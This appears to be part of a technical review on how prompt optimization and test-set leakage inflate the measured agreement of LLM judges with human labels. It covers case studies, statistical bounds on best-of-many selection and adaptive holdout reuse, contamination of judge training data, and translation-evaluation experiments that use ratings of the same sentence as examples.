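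The optimizers ran after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. They could use only earlier turns, so the judge graded every turn with a prompt written before that turn arrived. The reported errors therefore fairly measure how each prompt did on new cases, which is rare in research on optimizers. The methods did have one small advantage, because the researchers had picked them by screening 23 configurations on other streams from the same benchmark.

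After turn 214, the distribution of human scores changed abruptly. The table shows the GPT judge's results on the "Low–First" streams. Each figure is the change in the judge's mean absolute error relative to the original, unoptimized prompt, so negative numbers are improvements. All figures are medians of three streams.

| Method | Before the change (turns 164–214) | Just after it (215–265) | After the next update (266–417) | End (418–500) |
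|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium rubric synthesis | −58.0% | +12.1% | −10.8% | −24.9% |
| SIMBA, then medium rubric synthesis | −57.9% | −6.8% | −5.4% | −34.0% |
| GEPA, then TPE | −50.6% | −20.5% | −25.9% | −27.0% |
| TPE alone | −10.5% | −5.1% | −9.3% | −10.9% |

Before the change, medium rubric synthesis had cut the error by more than half. Immediately afterwards, it did worse than the original prompt. By the end it again did better, but its advantage was less than half what it had been before the change.

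Kleinkop and colleagues say that the pattern is consistent with a prompt that had become too specialised, but that their experiments don't establish overfitting as the cause. The prompt did very well on new turns as long as they resembled the old ones, so it had captured something real about them. It may have captured, for example, which scores were common in the first part of the stream. That would reduce the error there and increase it once other scores became common.

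The percentages also make the reversal look larger than it was, because the original prompt did better in the second comparison. The judge's error with the optimized prompt rose from 0.37 points to 0.66, while its error with the original prompt, which follows from the other figures, fell from between 0.8 and 0.9 points to about 0.6.

On another kind of stream, called "Split", the same method did much worse. Its error was 77.7% above the original prompt's just after the change and 106.4% above it after the next update, though it ended 35.8% below. The update at turn 265 probably failed to help because of the timing of the labels. The optimizer wrote new criteria from turns 164 to 265, about half of which came after the change. But it chose among those criteria using turns 96 to 163, which all came before the change, and a development set of old cases can lead it to reject the prompt that new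 cases need.

A change in the cases doesn't always reduce a fitted prompt's advantage over the original. On the third kind of stream, "Easy", medium rubric synthesis was only 1.3% better than the original prompt before the change and 27.4% better just after it. Results also depended on the judge. With Gemma 4, a medium-sized version of SIMBA kept the error at least 28% below the original prompt's in every period of the "Low–First" and "Split" streams.

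Updating the prompt soon after errors rise can reduce overall error. When the researchers ran medium rubric synthesis in response to recent errors instead of on a schedule, its overall error on "Low–First" fell from 0.53 to 0.47. However, this approach requires a correct human rating immediately after every turn, which few deployed systems get.

### One tuned prompt, five judges

Researchers can also run the search by hand, and the same problem arises. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models write less faithfully about facts that contradict what they have learned. They gave nine models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak topics. Some lists were true, some were false because names and dates had been swapped, and some were fictional. The models turned each list into sentences in English,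 Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, and a judge rated how faithful the result was from 1 to 5.

The researchers labelled 540 outputs themselves and revised the judge's prompt repeatedly until the ratings of one judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, came closer to their own. Then they froze the prompt, labelled another 108 outputs and ran five judges on both samples. The table shows weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

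| Judge | 540 tuning cases | 108 held-out cases | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning | 0.776 | 0.755 | −0.021 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 | −0.005 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | −0.001 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 | +0.050 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | −0.205 |

Kochelka and colleagues suspect that overfitting caused DeepSeek's drop in agreement on the held-out cases, and the other four judges' results strengthen that explanation. Those judges gave exactly the same rating as the researchers more often on the held-out cases than on the tuning cases, whereas harder cases or less careful labels should have lowered agreement for every judge. The prompt revisions were based only on DeepSeek's mistakes. Some revisions probably corrected quirks in how DeepSeek handled particular tuning cases, which would help neither the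 other judges nor DeepSeek on new cases.

The held-out sample is small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. DeepSeek matched the human rating exactly on 54.8% of the tuning cases and 48.1% of the held-out ones. The difference is about seven cases in 108, which could easily be chance. The fall in weighted kappa looks larger partly because a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement, so a few large disagreements can lower it a lot. DeepSeek was also the weakest judge on the tuning cases, even with a prompt made for it, and may be erratic on any small sample. It would help to run the original prompt on both samples. If DeepSeek's agreement fell just as far with that prompt, the tuning wouldn't be the cause.

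A different judge would have changed the paper's main finding. With Kimi as the judge, sentences based on false facts scored only 0.049 points lower than sentences based on true ones. With DeepSeek, the difference on the same sentences was 0.177 points. Using DeepSeek, the paper could have reported that models write noticeably less faithfully when the data is false. DeepSeek's agreement with humans on the tuning cases wouldn't have looked alarming, since 80.9% of its ratings were within one point of the human ones. The researchers thank their anonymous reviewers for encouraging them to use a better judge.

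Even Kimi's small difference is hard to interpret. Kimi rated outputs based on true facts 0.35 points higher than the researchers did, but outputs based on false facts only 0.16 points higher. This 0.19-point bias toward true facts is several times larger than the effect the study set out to measure. A high kappa on held-out cases doesn't rule out such a bias. To detect it, researchers have to compare the judge's errors between the groups they are studying.

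### Ten test questions

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) describes a judge built for ChatInvent, an assistant that AstraZeneca uses to design molecules and plan how to make them. Five experts rated ChatInvent's replies to 30 questions on completeness, relevance, clarity of structure and adherence to its intended scope. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed best with the experts' majority vote, so the researchers tried to improve it with worked examples.

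Twenty of the questions formed the example pool, and the other ten were used to test the judge. A simple optimizer that places labelled cases in the prompt kept eight examples. Each rating earned 1 point if it matched the experts' rating, 0.5 if it was one step away on a three-step scale and 0 if it was two steps away. The average score rose from 0.800 without examples to 0.862 with them.

Ten questions with four ratings each give 40 ratings, so the judge scored 32 points without examples and 34.5 with them. The improvement amounts to five ratings moving one step closer to the experts'. If exactly five ratings changed, and each was equally likely to get better or worse, all five would improve by chance one time in 32. The evidence is weaker if other ratings also changed and cancelled out. The four ratings of each reply also aren't independent, so a single unusual reply could account for most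 of the gain, which weakens the evidence further.

The ten test questions may also resemble the examples in the judge's prompt. The researchers wrote 20 original questions, had a language model rephrase each in four ways for a total of 100, and drew the 30 from these. At least ten of the 30 must therefore share an original with another of the 30. If all the draws were random, about three of the ten test questions would be rephrasings of one in the prompt, though usually about different molecules. The result might then be too optimistic for a new kind of request.

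The experts' majority vote was also never negative on relevancy or clarity, two of the four ratings, so a judge that always gave full marks would have done well on both.

If the examples had made the judge much worse, a test of ten questions would probably have shown it, but ten questions are too few to determine whether the true gain is 6 points, 1 point or nothing. The researchers call the evaluation set "deliberately small" and explain that the experts' time was limited. Their stronger result, measured on all 30 questions, is that the judge agreed fairly well with the experts before any optimization.

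### Gaps between development and test agreement

Few studies of optimized judges report agreement on both the development set and a separate test set. Lu and colleagues report both for three optimizers on three of LinkedIn's judging tasks. Their own optimizer, SPEAR, is an AI agent that writes and runs code to find patterns in the judge's mistakes. The table shows kappa with human labels, averaged over three runs of the finished judge.

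| Task | Optimizer | Development | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound inference | SPEAR | 0.895 | 0.979 | +0.08 |
| Unsound inference | TextGrad | 0.903 | 1.000 | +0.10 |
| Unsound inference | GEPA | 0.808 | 0.947 | +0.14 |
| Employment type | SPEAR | 0.820 | 0.377 | −0.44 |
| Employment type | TextGrad | 0.497 | 0.163 | −0.33 |
| Employment type | GEPA | 0.480 | 0.691 | +0.21 |
| Job location | SPEAR | 0.845 | 0.594 | −0.25 |
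| Job location | TextGrad | 0.216 | 0.009 | −0.21 |
| Job location | GEPA | 0.456 | 0.173 | −0.28 |

These changes are probably due more to small samples than to overfitting. Each set had only 65 cases, and the two sets were halves of a batch of 130 that the search had apparently already used to choose prompts, so the test half wasn't fully independent. On job location, all three optimizers lost between 0.21 and 0.28, and on unsound inference all three gained. The simplest explanation is that one half of the batch was harder for the first task and easier for the second. The optimizers differed greatly from each other only on employment type. Lu and colleagues attribute SPEAR's drop there mainly to the small sample, in which a few borderline cases can move kappa by more than 0.1.

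Chance variation between searches matters about as much. In one run on job location, SPEAR reached a kappa of 0.76 on the batch of 130. Another run reached 0.254, and the average of seven runs was 0.483. Reporting only the best of several runs would greatly overstate the optimizer's typical performance.

A small development set can also fail to show an important difference between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts for checking whether a source supported a claim each got 16 of 24 development cases right, but on 120 held-out cases, one got ten more right than the other.

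Some searches show no gap between training and held-out results. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a language model revised the instructions for writing grading criteria so that a judge would prefer expert-written sections of research papers to model-written versions. Over seven rounds, the results on five held-out papers rose roughly in step with those on the eight training papers. However, seven rounds leave little room for overfitting, and the study measured the judge's preference for expert writing, not its agreement with human verdicts.

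The best measurements of the gap come from tasks other than judging. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) ran GEPA on three tasks with known answers and tested the resulting prompts on 600 cases that the optimizer hadn't used. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when GEPA chose prompts using a development set of 16 cases.

| Task | Gain on the development set | Gain on 600 new cases |
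|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type (TREC) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Sorting bank customers' requests (Banking77) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 development cases, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. Judges probably behave similarly, because choosing a verdict is much like choosing the right category for a question. However, human labels are noisier than the answers to these tasks.

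The larger development set made the scores GEPA reported more accurate but didn't lead to better prompts. When GEPA ran for longer on TREC, accuracy on new cases rose by 18.5 points with 16 development cases and 19.0 with 256. Another optimizer, MIPROv2, benefited from the larger set, gaining 11.4 points on TREC instead of 5.8. A small development set can therefore lead to a good prompt, but the team needs other test cases to measure how good it is.

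False gains were also large when the starting prompt was already good. Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from the best prompt it had found and again gave it 16 development cases. The reported improvement was 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points. Many teams are in this position when they try to get slightly better agreement with human labels from a judge that already works fairly well.

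*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that check citations, warns that "prompt optimizers leak by default". It let the optimizer GEPA use 200 development entries and tested the resulting prompt on 831 others. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) had less protection against leakage, because it measured its judge's agreement on the same human reviews that guided the prompt's revisions. The researchers revised the prompt about 50 times with help from an AI agent, and the judge's kappa against those reviews rose from 0.37 to 0.55. They knew that kappa could vary by about 0.13 between runs of the same prompt, so they tested one change at a time, ignored small movements and rejected edits that gave the right score for the wrong reason. They also tried revisions on additional items, but the judge's agreement on new cases could still be noticeably lower than 0.55.

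## How much leakage can inflate measured agreement: the statistics

Leakage can inflate a judge's measured agreement by from a fraction of a point to nearly 20 points, depending on how information gets from the test set into the prompt. For most of these routes, simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the inflation.

In the calculations below, the judge has a true agreement of 80%, meaning it would match the human label on 80% of a very large number of new answers. The test set has 100 answers unless stated otherwise.

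### Five routes from the test set to the judge

Leakage affected other kinds of prediction long before anyone used language models as judges. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, found reports of it in 17 fields of research and sorted the errors into eight types. The table lists the main ways leakage can occur with a judge and the closest of those types for each.

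| Route | Example | Closest type in Kapoor and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|
| Copied test case | The prompt shows the human verdict on "July 1969", and the test set contains the same answer. | Duplicates in the training and test data |
| Near-duplicate | The prompt shows the verdict on "the summer of 1969", another answer to the same question. | Related cases in the training and test data |
| Selection by test score | The team runs 40 prompts on the test set and reports the best score. | Choosing features with the help of test data |
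| Criteria written after reading the test cases | The team sees that people rejected "July 1969" and adds a rule about incomplete answers. | No separate test set |
| Training on the dataset | The judge model saw the test cases and their labels during training. | Duplicates in the training and test data |

Another of the eight types of leakage is giving a model information it shouldn't have, such as a patient's blood-pressure drugs when the task is to predict high blood pressure. A reference answer that someone rewords after seeing the human verdict belongs to this type.

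Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined studies of civil war prediction in which complex machine-learning models had seemed to beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Once they corrected the leakage, the advantage essentially disappeared in every study. Readers could not have found the errors from the papers alone. By May 2024, their Princeton University project website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, listed 648 affected papers in 30 fields.

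### Copied cases

Suppose the prompt contains k of the N test cases with their human labels, and the judge repeats those labels when it grades the same cases. If its true agreement is A, then:

measured agreement = (k + (N − k) × A) / N

With eight copied cases out of 100, measured agreement is (8 + 92 × 0.80) / 100, or 81.6%. Leakage adds only 1.6 points because the judge would have graded most of the eight correctly anyway. With 50 copied cases, as in a many-shot prompt, measured agreement would be 90%.

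The same leak inflates kappa more than raw agreement. The Apollo judge agreed with a human on 82 of 100 answers and had a kappa of 0.31. Eight typical copied cases would raise its raw agreement by 1.4 points, to 83.4%, and its kappa to about 0.37.

The formula assumes that the copied cases are typical, but some teams choose worked examples that the judge got wrong, as in the ALLURE method. Suppose the judge disagreed with people on 20 of the 100 test answers and the team puts eight of those 20 in the prompt. The judge now matches the human label on 88 answers. The excess is 8 points instead of the 1.6 the formula gives, even if the examples make no difference to how the judge grades new answers.

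### Near-duplicates and retrieval

A near-duplicate of a test case can also leak its label. Let s be the share of test cases that have a near-duplicate in the prompt, c the rate at which the judge copies the near-duplicate's label, and q the rate at which that label is right for the test case. Then:

measured agreement = (1 − s) × A + s × (c × q + (1 − c) × A)

This simplifies to A + s × c × (q − A). If s is 0.4, c is 0.5 and q is 0.95, measured agreement is 83%, or 3 points too high. These values are illustrative, and a team would have to estimate its own.

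Copying raises measured agreement only if q is greater than A. Two answers to the same question often deserve different verdicts. If the prompt shows that people accepted "20 July 1969" and the judge copies that verdict for "July 1969", the judge will be wrong. With q at 0.6 instead of 0.95, measured agreement would fall to 76%.

When the prompt always contains the same eight examples, s is usually small, because eight examples can resemble only a limited number of test cases. Retrieval removes this limit by finding the most similar labelled case for every answer. Suppose a team has nine systems' answers to each question, as Thakur and colleagues did, and moves a random tenth of the answers into its example pool. The pool will then contain another answer to the same question for about 57% of the remaining answers. If the team moves half, nearly all the remaining answers will have a match.

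If every test case has a near-duplicate in the prompt, the judge copies the duplicate's label 90% of the time, and q is 0.95, measured agreement reaches 93.5%. A judge that always copied would score 95% even if it could not grade a new answer.

The leak is larger still if retrieval can find the test case itself. Then q is 1, and a judge that copies 90% of the time scores 98%. tianpan.co's *The Eval Set That Started Leaking Into Your Prompt* describes how a team can get into this position without noticing. The team has only one file of labelled cases, so it uses that file for evaluation and later for retrieval into the prompt. Its benchmark score then rises for four quarters while users become no more satisfied. The story is an illustration rather than a measurement, but each step is plausible.

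Kapoor and Narayanan don't count near-duplicates as leakage when the claim is about new cases that are related to the old ones in the same way. If a judge in use will have people's annotations of other responses to the same prompt, as in *PrivacyAlign*, the team should test it with such annotations. But the team shouldn't then use the results to make a claim about unfamiliar prompts. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a medical study that trained and tested on samples from the same patients but made a claim about new patients.

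### The best of 40 prompts

A team can inflate measured agreement without putting a single test case in the prompt. Suppose it writes 40 prompts, all with a true agreement of 80%, and runs each on the 100 test answers. The scores will differ by luck, and the typical size of that luck, the standard error, is:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04

If the prompts' errors are independent, the highest of the 40 scores will be about 2.16 standard errors above the true value on average. The team would report about 88.6% for a prompt that is no better than the other 39. The next table gives the expected best score for other numbers of prompts and test answers, using the normal approximation.

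| Prompts tried | 100 test answers | 400 test answers | 1,600 test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.3% | 81.1% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 86.2% | 83.1% | 81.5% |
| 40 | 88.6% | 84.3% | 82.2% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 85.0% | 82.5% |

Each extra prompt adds less than the one before it, and a test set four times as large halves the excess.

In practice, some prompts are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. Suppose the prompts' true agreement averages 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest scorer of 40 prompts would then show about 89.7% agreement on 100 answers, but its true agreement would be about 81.9%. Four fifths of its apparent lead over the average prompt would be luck. Hu and Tang saw a similar drop when GEPA's gains on 16 development cases shrank or disappeared on new cases.

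The excess is smaller when the prompts make the same errors. All 40 prompts run on the same judge model, so some answers will be easy to judge and others hard whatever the wording. Suppose every prompt gets the same 70 answers right and the same 10 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 20. Average agreement is still 80%, but the prompts' scores can differ only on those 20 answers. The standard deviation of the scores falls from 4 points to about 2.2, and the best prompt scores about 84.8% instead of 88.6%.

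*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) examined a contest to predict photo quality on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. They could see their scores on 3,600 test cases during the contest, while another 8,400 decided the final ranking. The teams overfitted very little to the visible scores. When Blum and Hardt rescored the top 50 submissions on random subsets of the final cases, the scores tended to rise and fall together, which they attributed to similar programs failing on the same cases. The low overfitting is only partly reassuring for language-model judges, because few teams developing judges have 3,600 human labels.

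Shared errors reduce the winning prompt's advantage, but the test set can still be unrepresentative. If the 100 answers happen to be easy, every prompt will score too high, including the one the team started with.

### A limit on the luck

It is also possible to calculate a limit that holds however the prompts' errors are related. For a single prompt that the team fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that measured and true agreement differ by more than ε. That chance is at most 2 × exp(−2ε²N). With K prompts, the chance that at least one is that far off is at most K times as large. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives:

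ε = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2N))

For 40 prompts, 100 test answers and a δ of 0.05, ε is about 0.19, so all 40 scores are within 19 points of their true values with at least 95% probability. This limit is more than twice the average excess of 8.6 points because it also covers unlucky test sets and any pattern of errors. The team would need about 1,500 labelled answers to lower the limit to 5 points.

K has to include every prompt that the search could have chosen, even those it never tried. The search by Kleinkop and colleagues had 2.4 billion possible sets of examples, which would raise the limit for 100 test answers from 0.19 to about 0.36. The increase is modest for such a large K because the formula uses the logarithm of K. If the team fixes the list of possible prompts in advance, the limit holds however the search chooses among them.

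### Scores that guide the next prompt

Most teams write each prompt after seeing how the earlier ones scored, rather than fixing a list in advance, so the 40th prompt depends on the 39 scores before it. Even if the team learns only whether each prompt beat the previous best, there are about a trillion possible sequences of results (2 to the power of 40), and each could lead to a different prompt. Using that number for K gives a limit of about 0.40, which is too loose to be useful for a judge that scores 80%.

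Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generalize this counting argument in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If everything an analyst has learned from the held-out cases fits into k bits, it can have led to at most 2 to the power of k different next steps, so the risk of a misleading result grows by at most that factor. Held-out cases therefore remain trustworthy for longer when the analyst learns less from them.

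Dwork and colleagues also showed how misleading reused cases can be. They generated 20,000 cases with random labels and 10,000 variables unrelated to the labels, then held out half of the cases. They kept the variables that seemed related to the label in both halves and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out half, although no classifier's true accuracy on random labels can exceed 50%. The score was misleading even with 10,000 held-out cases because the researchers had used those cases to check each variable. A team that tries dozens of small rules on its test set and keeps all those that raise the score is doing something similar.

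Their solution is a program called Thresholdout, which controls access to the held-out cases. When the analyst submits a classifier, the program compares the classifier's scores on the training and held-out cases. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

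Thresholdout prevented the false result in the experiment with random labels, but its formal guarantee requires far more data than judge developers have. The theorem's formula requires more than a million labelled cases to check 40 prompts to within 10 points with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiments than their proof requires.

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler. It reports a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. They tested it with an attack that submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50% and combines them by majority vote. The false gain grows with the square root of the number of guesses when the attacker sees every score, but no faster than the logarithm of that number with the Ladder.

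This may explain why reusing test sets often does less harm than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt point out that analysts who only check whether a new version scores well above the previous best are in effect already using the Ladder. A team that keeps rewording its prompt for gains of half a point does not get this protection.

### Rules written after reading the test cases

Reading the test cases can leak more than seeing the scores, because a case and its label contain more information than a single number. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) calls the usual way of writing prompts "manual overfitting", in which a person tries a prompt on a few visible inputs, reads the outputs and revises the prompt without checking it on other inputs.

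Even sensible rules can produce a false gain. Suppose the judge makes 20 kinds of mistake, each of which affects 1% of answers. Among 100 test answers, some kinds will appear two or three times by chance and others not at all. The team reads the answers and writes a rule for every kind that appears at least twice. Assume each rule eliminates its kind of mistake and causes no new ones.

On average, the team will write about five rules, which together will correct about 12.6 verdicts in the test set. Measured agreement rises from 80% to 92.6%, but true agreement rises only to 85.3%, because each rule corrects 1% of new answers. Each rule is a real improvement, but the team chose it because the test set contained unusually many cases that needed it.

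### Short prompts and long prompts

Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* that prompts overfit surprisingly little. They studied CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each category. Their program built these texts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it tried all 49,408 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary and kept the one that gave the best accuracy on the training images.

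The prompts overfit less than one might expect from such a thorough search. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, the error rate was 2.3% on the training images and 2.8% on the test images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the rates were 14.2% and 18.0%. When the researchers replaced some training labels with random ones, accuracy fell on both the training and the test images, so the prompts hadn't memorised the false labels.

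Akinwande and colleagues explain this with another counting argument. The number of short texts is limited, and a language model assigns most of them very low probability. A short prompt can therefore store few peculiarities of individual training cases, whereas a large neural network can memorise random labels.

These results depend on having many labelled cases. When the same search used only 20 images per category on CIFAR-10 (200 in total), the error rate was 2.0% on those images and 13.8% on the test images. Many judge developers have 200 labels or fewer, so they could see a gap of this size. A handwritten prompt would probably overfit less, though, because no person tries 50,000 alternatives for each word.

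A prompt with many worked examples is much longer than CLIP's texts. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that the number of labelled cases must grow roughly in proportion to the prompt's length to guarantee, for every possible model and dataset, that results on those cases carry over to new ones. With too few cases, a prompt can do well on all of them and fail on almost all others.

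That theorem describes the worst case, with a model designed to memorise, so real judges should do much better. Its guarantee is also too loose to use. For a 500-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the formula requires over 17 million labelled cases to keep the gap within 5 points.

The length of a few-shot prompt can also exaggerate how freely a search can fit it to the test set. Eight long examples may fill thousands of tokens, but there are only about 10.5 million ways to choose eight from a pool of 32, ignoring order, which is fewer than the number of possible two-token texts. If the pool contains no test cases, the number of choices is a better guide to the risk than the length of the prompt.

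### The labels behind a few-shot prompt

Even when a separate test set prevents inflated agreement, a team can understate how many labels its judge needed. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, pointed out that researchers who reported learning from a handful of examples had often used many more to choose the prompt. They reserved the term "true few-shot learning" for cases where no other labelled data is available.

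The study tested nine language models on 41 kinds of factual question, with five examples and an average of 12 candidate prompts for each kind. Prompts chosen using only the five examples were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the prompts that did best on held-out cases. For most of the models, the chosen prompt beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time.

The models are old and weren't judges, but labels should be counted the same way for judges. If a team used 200 labels to choose the wording of a judge's prompt that contains four worked examples, the judge needed 204 labels, and the team shouldn't present its result as evidence that four are enough.

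### A judge trained on the test data

Akinwande and colleagues assumed that CLIP had never seen the images in their experiments, but they couldn't check because its training data isn't public. The same problem arises with judge models, which may have trained on the many datasets of human verdicts available online. Splitting such a dataset into examples and test cases doesn't help if the model has seen both parts. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title term for a different problem, a judge's bias toward models that trained on data from the judge or a related model.

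Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, looked for signs of such training in 12 language models, including several versions of GPT-3. They compared each model's performance on datasets released before and after its developers collected its training data. The models were more likely to beat a strategy of always giving the most common label on the earlier datasets. When a dataset was released later and there was no sign that a model had seen the task, the model rarely beat that strategy by a statistically significant margin.

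Models trained specifically for each dataset did about equally well on old and new ones, which suggests that the later datasets were not simply harder. The study shows that this route for leakage exists, but not how much it matters now, because today's judges are much stronger than the models it tested.

If the judge reproduces the labels of some test cases from memory, the formula for copied cases applies, with k as the number of those cases. This can hide a real improvement because it may happen under any prompt. Suppose two prompts have true agreement of 80% and 84%, and the judge reproduces half of the labels from memory. The prompts will score 90% and 92%, so the difference shrinks from 4 points to 2. Memorization can also create a false gain if one prompt resembles the original dataset closely enough to make the judge reproduce more labels.

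A team can also expose its own test set. Li and Flanigan noticed that later GPT-3 models did unusually well on a dataset of Federal Reserve statements, even though the dataset came out after the models' training cutoff. Its creators had run early experiments on GPT-3 models, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have used data from those experiments in later updates. A team takes the same risk if it sends labelled cases as worked examples to an outside provider that trains on customers' requests.

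## Judges whose examples come from the data being evaluated

Some researchers deliberately take a judge's worked examples from the test set. A team that tests every new version of a system on the same few hundred questions soon has human grades for many older answers to each question, and these graded answers are obvious examples to show the judge. Whether this is leakage depends on what the team claims about the judge.

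### Earlier ratings of the same sentence

The closest experiment is in machine translation. *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One* (Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) used translations from the 2023 and 2024 editions of a yearly competition at the Conference on Machine Translation. Between 12 and 17 systems had translated each sentence, and human raters had marked the errors in every translation.

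The judge, called the Specialist, was Gemini 1.5 Pro. It graded one system at a time, and its prompt contained the human ratings of all the other systems' translations of the same sentence, but no ratings of the system being graded. For the Apollo question, the judge would grade "July 1969" with a prompt that shows how a person graded a dozen other systems' answers to that question.

The table gives F1 scores out of 100, calculated from the characters that the judge and the human marked as errors.

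| Judge | Examples in the prompt | 2023 test | 2024 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET, a model trained to find translation errors | None | 33.5 | 16.2 |
| Gemini | Ratings of one different sentence | 27.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemini | Ratings shuffled across sentences | 34.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemini (the Specialist) | Ratings of the same sentence | 51.6 | 35.6 |

All three Gemini prompts had the same number of examples from the same collection, so the Specialist's lead of 11 to 17 points over the shuffled version comes from matching the examples to the sentence. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 13 to 18 points from the same change on the 2023 test.

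Three rated translations per sentence were enough to beat XCOMET. The score rose steadily up to 7 examples for English–German and 12 for Chinese–English. Adding ratings of other sentences lowered it slightly.

### How much the judge copied

Different translation systems often make the same mistake in the same sentence, so a judge could score well by copying a human's earlier error marks. Finkelstein and colleagues tested this with a simple program called the Parrot. If a human had marked a phrase as an error in another translation of the sentence, the Parrot marked that phrase wherever it appeared in the new translation.

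The Parrot scored 27.6 on English–German and 36.5 on Chinese–English, compared with 45.7 and 57.5 for the Specialist, so the Specialist was doing more than copying. It also copied less when it had more examples, apparently because they showed which phrases the rater had accepted as well as which the rater had marked.

But the Parrot beat XCOMET, which scored 34.3, on Chinese–English even though the Parrot can't assess a translation at all. Ratings of one system's translations evidently reveal a lot about the ratings of another's.

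In a second test, the researchers deleted from the examples any translation identical to the one being graded and any error that the human had also marked in that translation. The Specialist's average score on the 2023 test fell from 51.6 to 44.5, so it kept a little under 60% of its lead over the shuffled version.

This test is too strict because deleting a real error from the examples suggests that the phrase is acceptable. It is also too lenient, because it deletes only exact matches. About two thirds of the errors that the judge marked in this test still contained, or were part of, an error in its examples. The study therefore rules out pure copying but doesn't show how much of the gain came from near-copies.

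The identical translations are a separate, small leak. Roughly one example in twenty was word for word the translation the judge was grading, with its human rating attached. This would be a mistake in most tests, but it is defensible here because a new system will also sometimes produce a translation that people have already rated, and reusing that rating is then correct.

### One rater's habits

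In most of the data, one person had rated all the translations of a given sentence, so the examples and the labels came from the same rater. The 2023 test also had a second round of ratings in which a different person rated each translation. When the researchers took the examples from that round, the Specialist's score fell to 30.8 on English–German and 38.8 on Chinese–English, about the same as with shuffled examples.

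The judge may have learned only what one person tends to mark. That would fit the translation study by Popov and colleagues, where examples helped much less when other people had done the marking. However, the two rounds of human ratings agreed at only 34.9 and 38.7, so a judge that works from one person's ratings can hardly match another person's much more closely than that, even if it has learned something general about the sentence.

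Results on the 2024 English–Spanish translations also suggest that the rater matters, because the researchers couldn't ensure that one person had rated every translation of a sentence in that set. In a version of the experiment where the judge scored each translation from 0 to 100, same-sentence examples raised its accuracy at ranking translations from 48.0% to 56.8% on English–German, but only from 68.4% to 68.6% on English–Spanish.

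The method has little support outside translation so far. Finkelstein and colleagues tried it on the chatbot comparisons in MT-Bench, where examples from the same question did not significantly improve on shuffled ones. With shuffled examples, the judge already agreed with people more than people agreed with each other, which left little room for a measurable gain.

*COMET-poly* (Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), a later translation study, found almost no benefit from showing scored translations to a prompted judge. When the judge, a 70-billion-parameter model, was given one other translation of the same sentence and its human score, the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores rose only from 0.266 to 0.276, and its rank correlation fell slightly. Retrieving a rated translation of a similar sentence from earlier competitions lowered the correlation to 0.195.

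A much smaller model that Züfle and colleagues trained to use such examples did benefit. Its rank correlation rose from 0.079 to 0.207 when it was given a scored translation of the same sentence, and to 0.116 when the translation was of a similar sentence. The examples therefore contained useful information, but the prompted judge didn't benefit from it. One likely reason is that a single score says less about a rater's standards than a dozen translations with their errors marked.

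### New systems or new inputs

Suppose a company grades each new version of its translation system on the same 500 sentences, and puts human ratings of ten older versions in the judge's prompt. The judge will have these ratings whenever the company uses it, so a test that includes them measures how well the judge will work in practice. The prompt contains no ratings of the new version. By Kapoor and Narayanan's standard, examples related to the test cases are not leakage if they will be related in the same way in real use.

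The method also saves money, because paying people once to rate a few systems on a fixed test is much cheaper than paying them again for every new version.

The same result is misleading if the company uses it to claim that its judge will do as well on sentences customers send tomorrow. Every test case has a near-duplicate in the prompt, but those new sentences have none because nobody has rated translations of them. The baselines of Finkelstein and colleagues suggest how large the error could be. When the prompt contained ratings of other sentences instead, the same judge scored 17 to 25 points lower on the 2023 test.

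Even the narrower claim about new systems may not hold for later ones. The researchers held out one system at a time, but the other systems came from the same year, and a system built two years later may make different mistakes.

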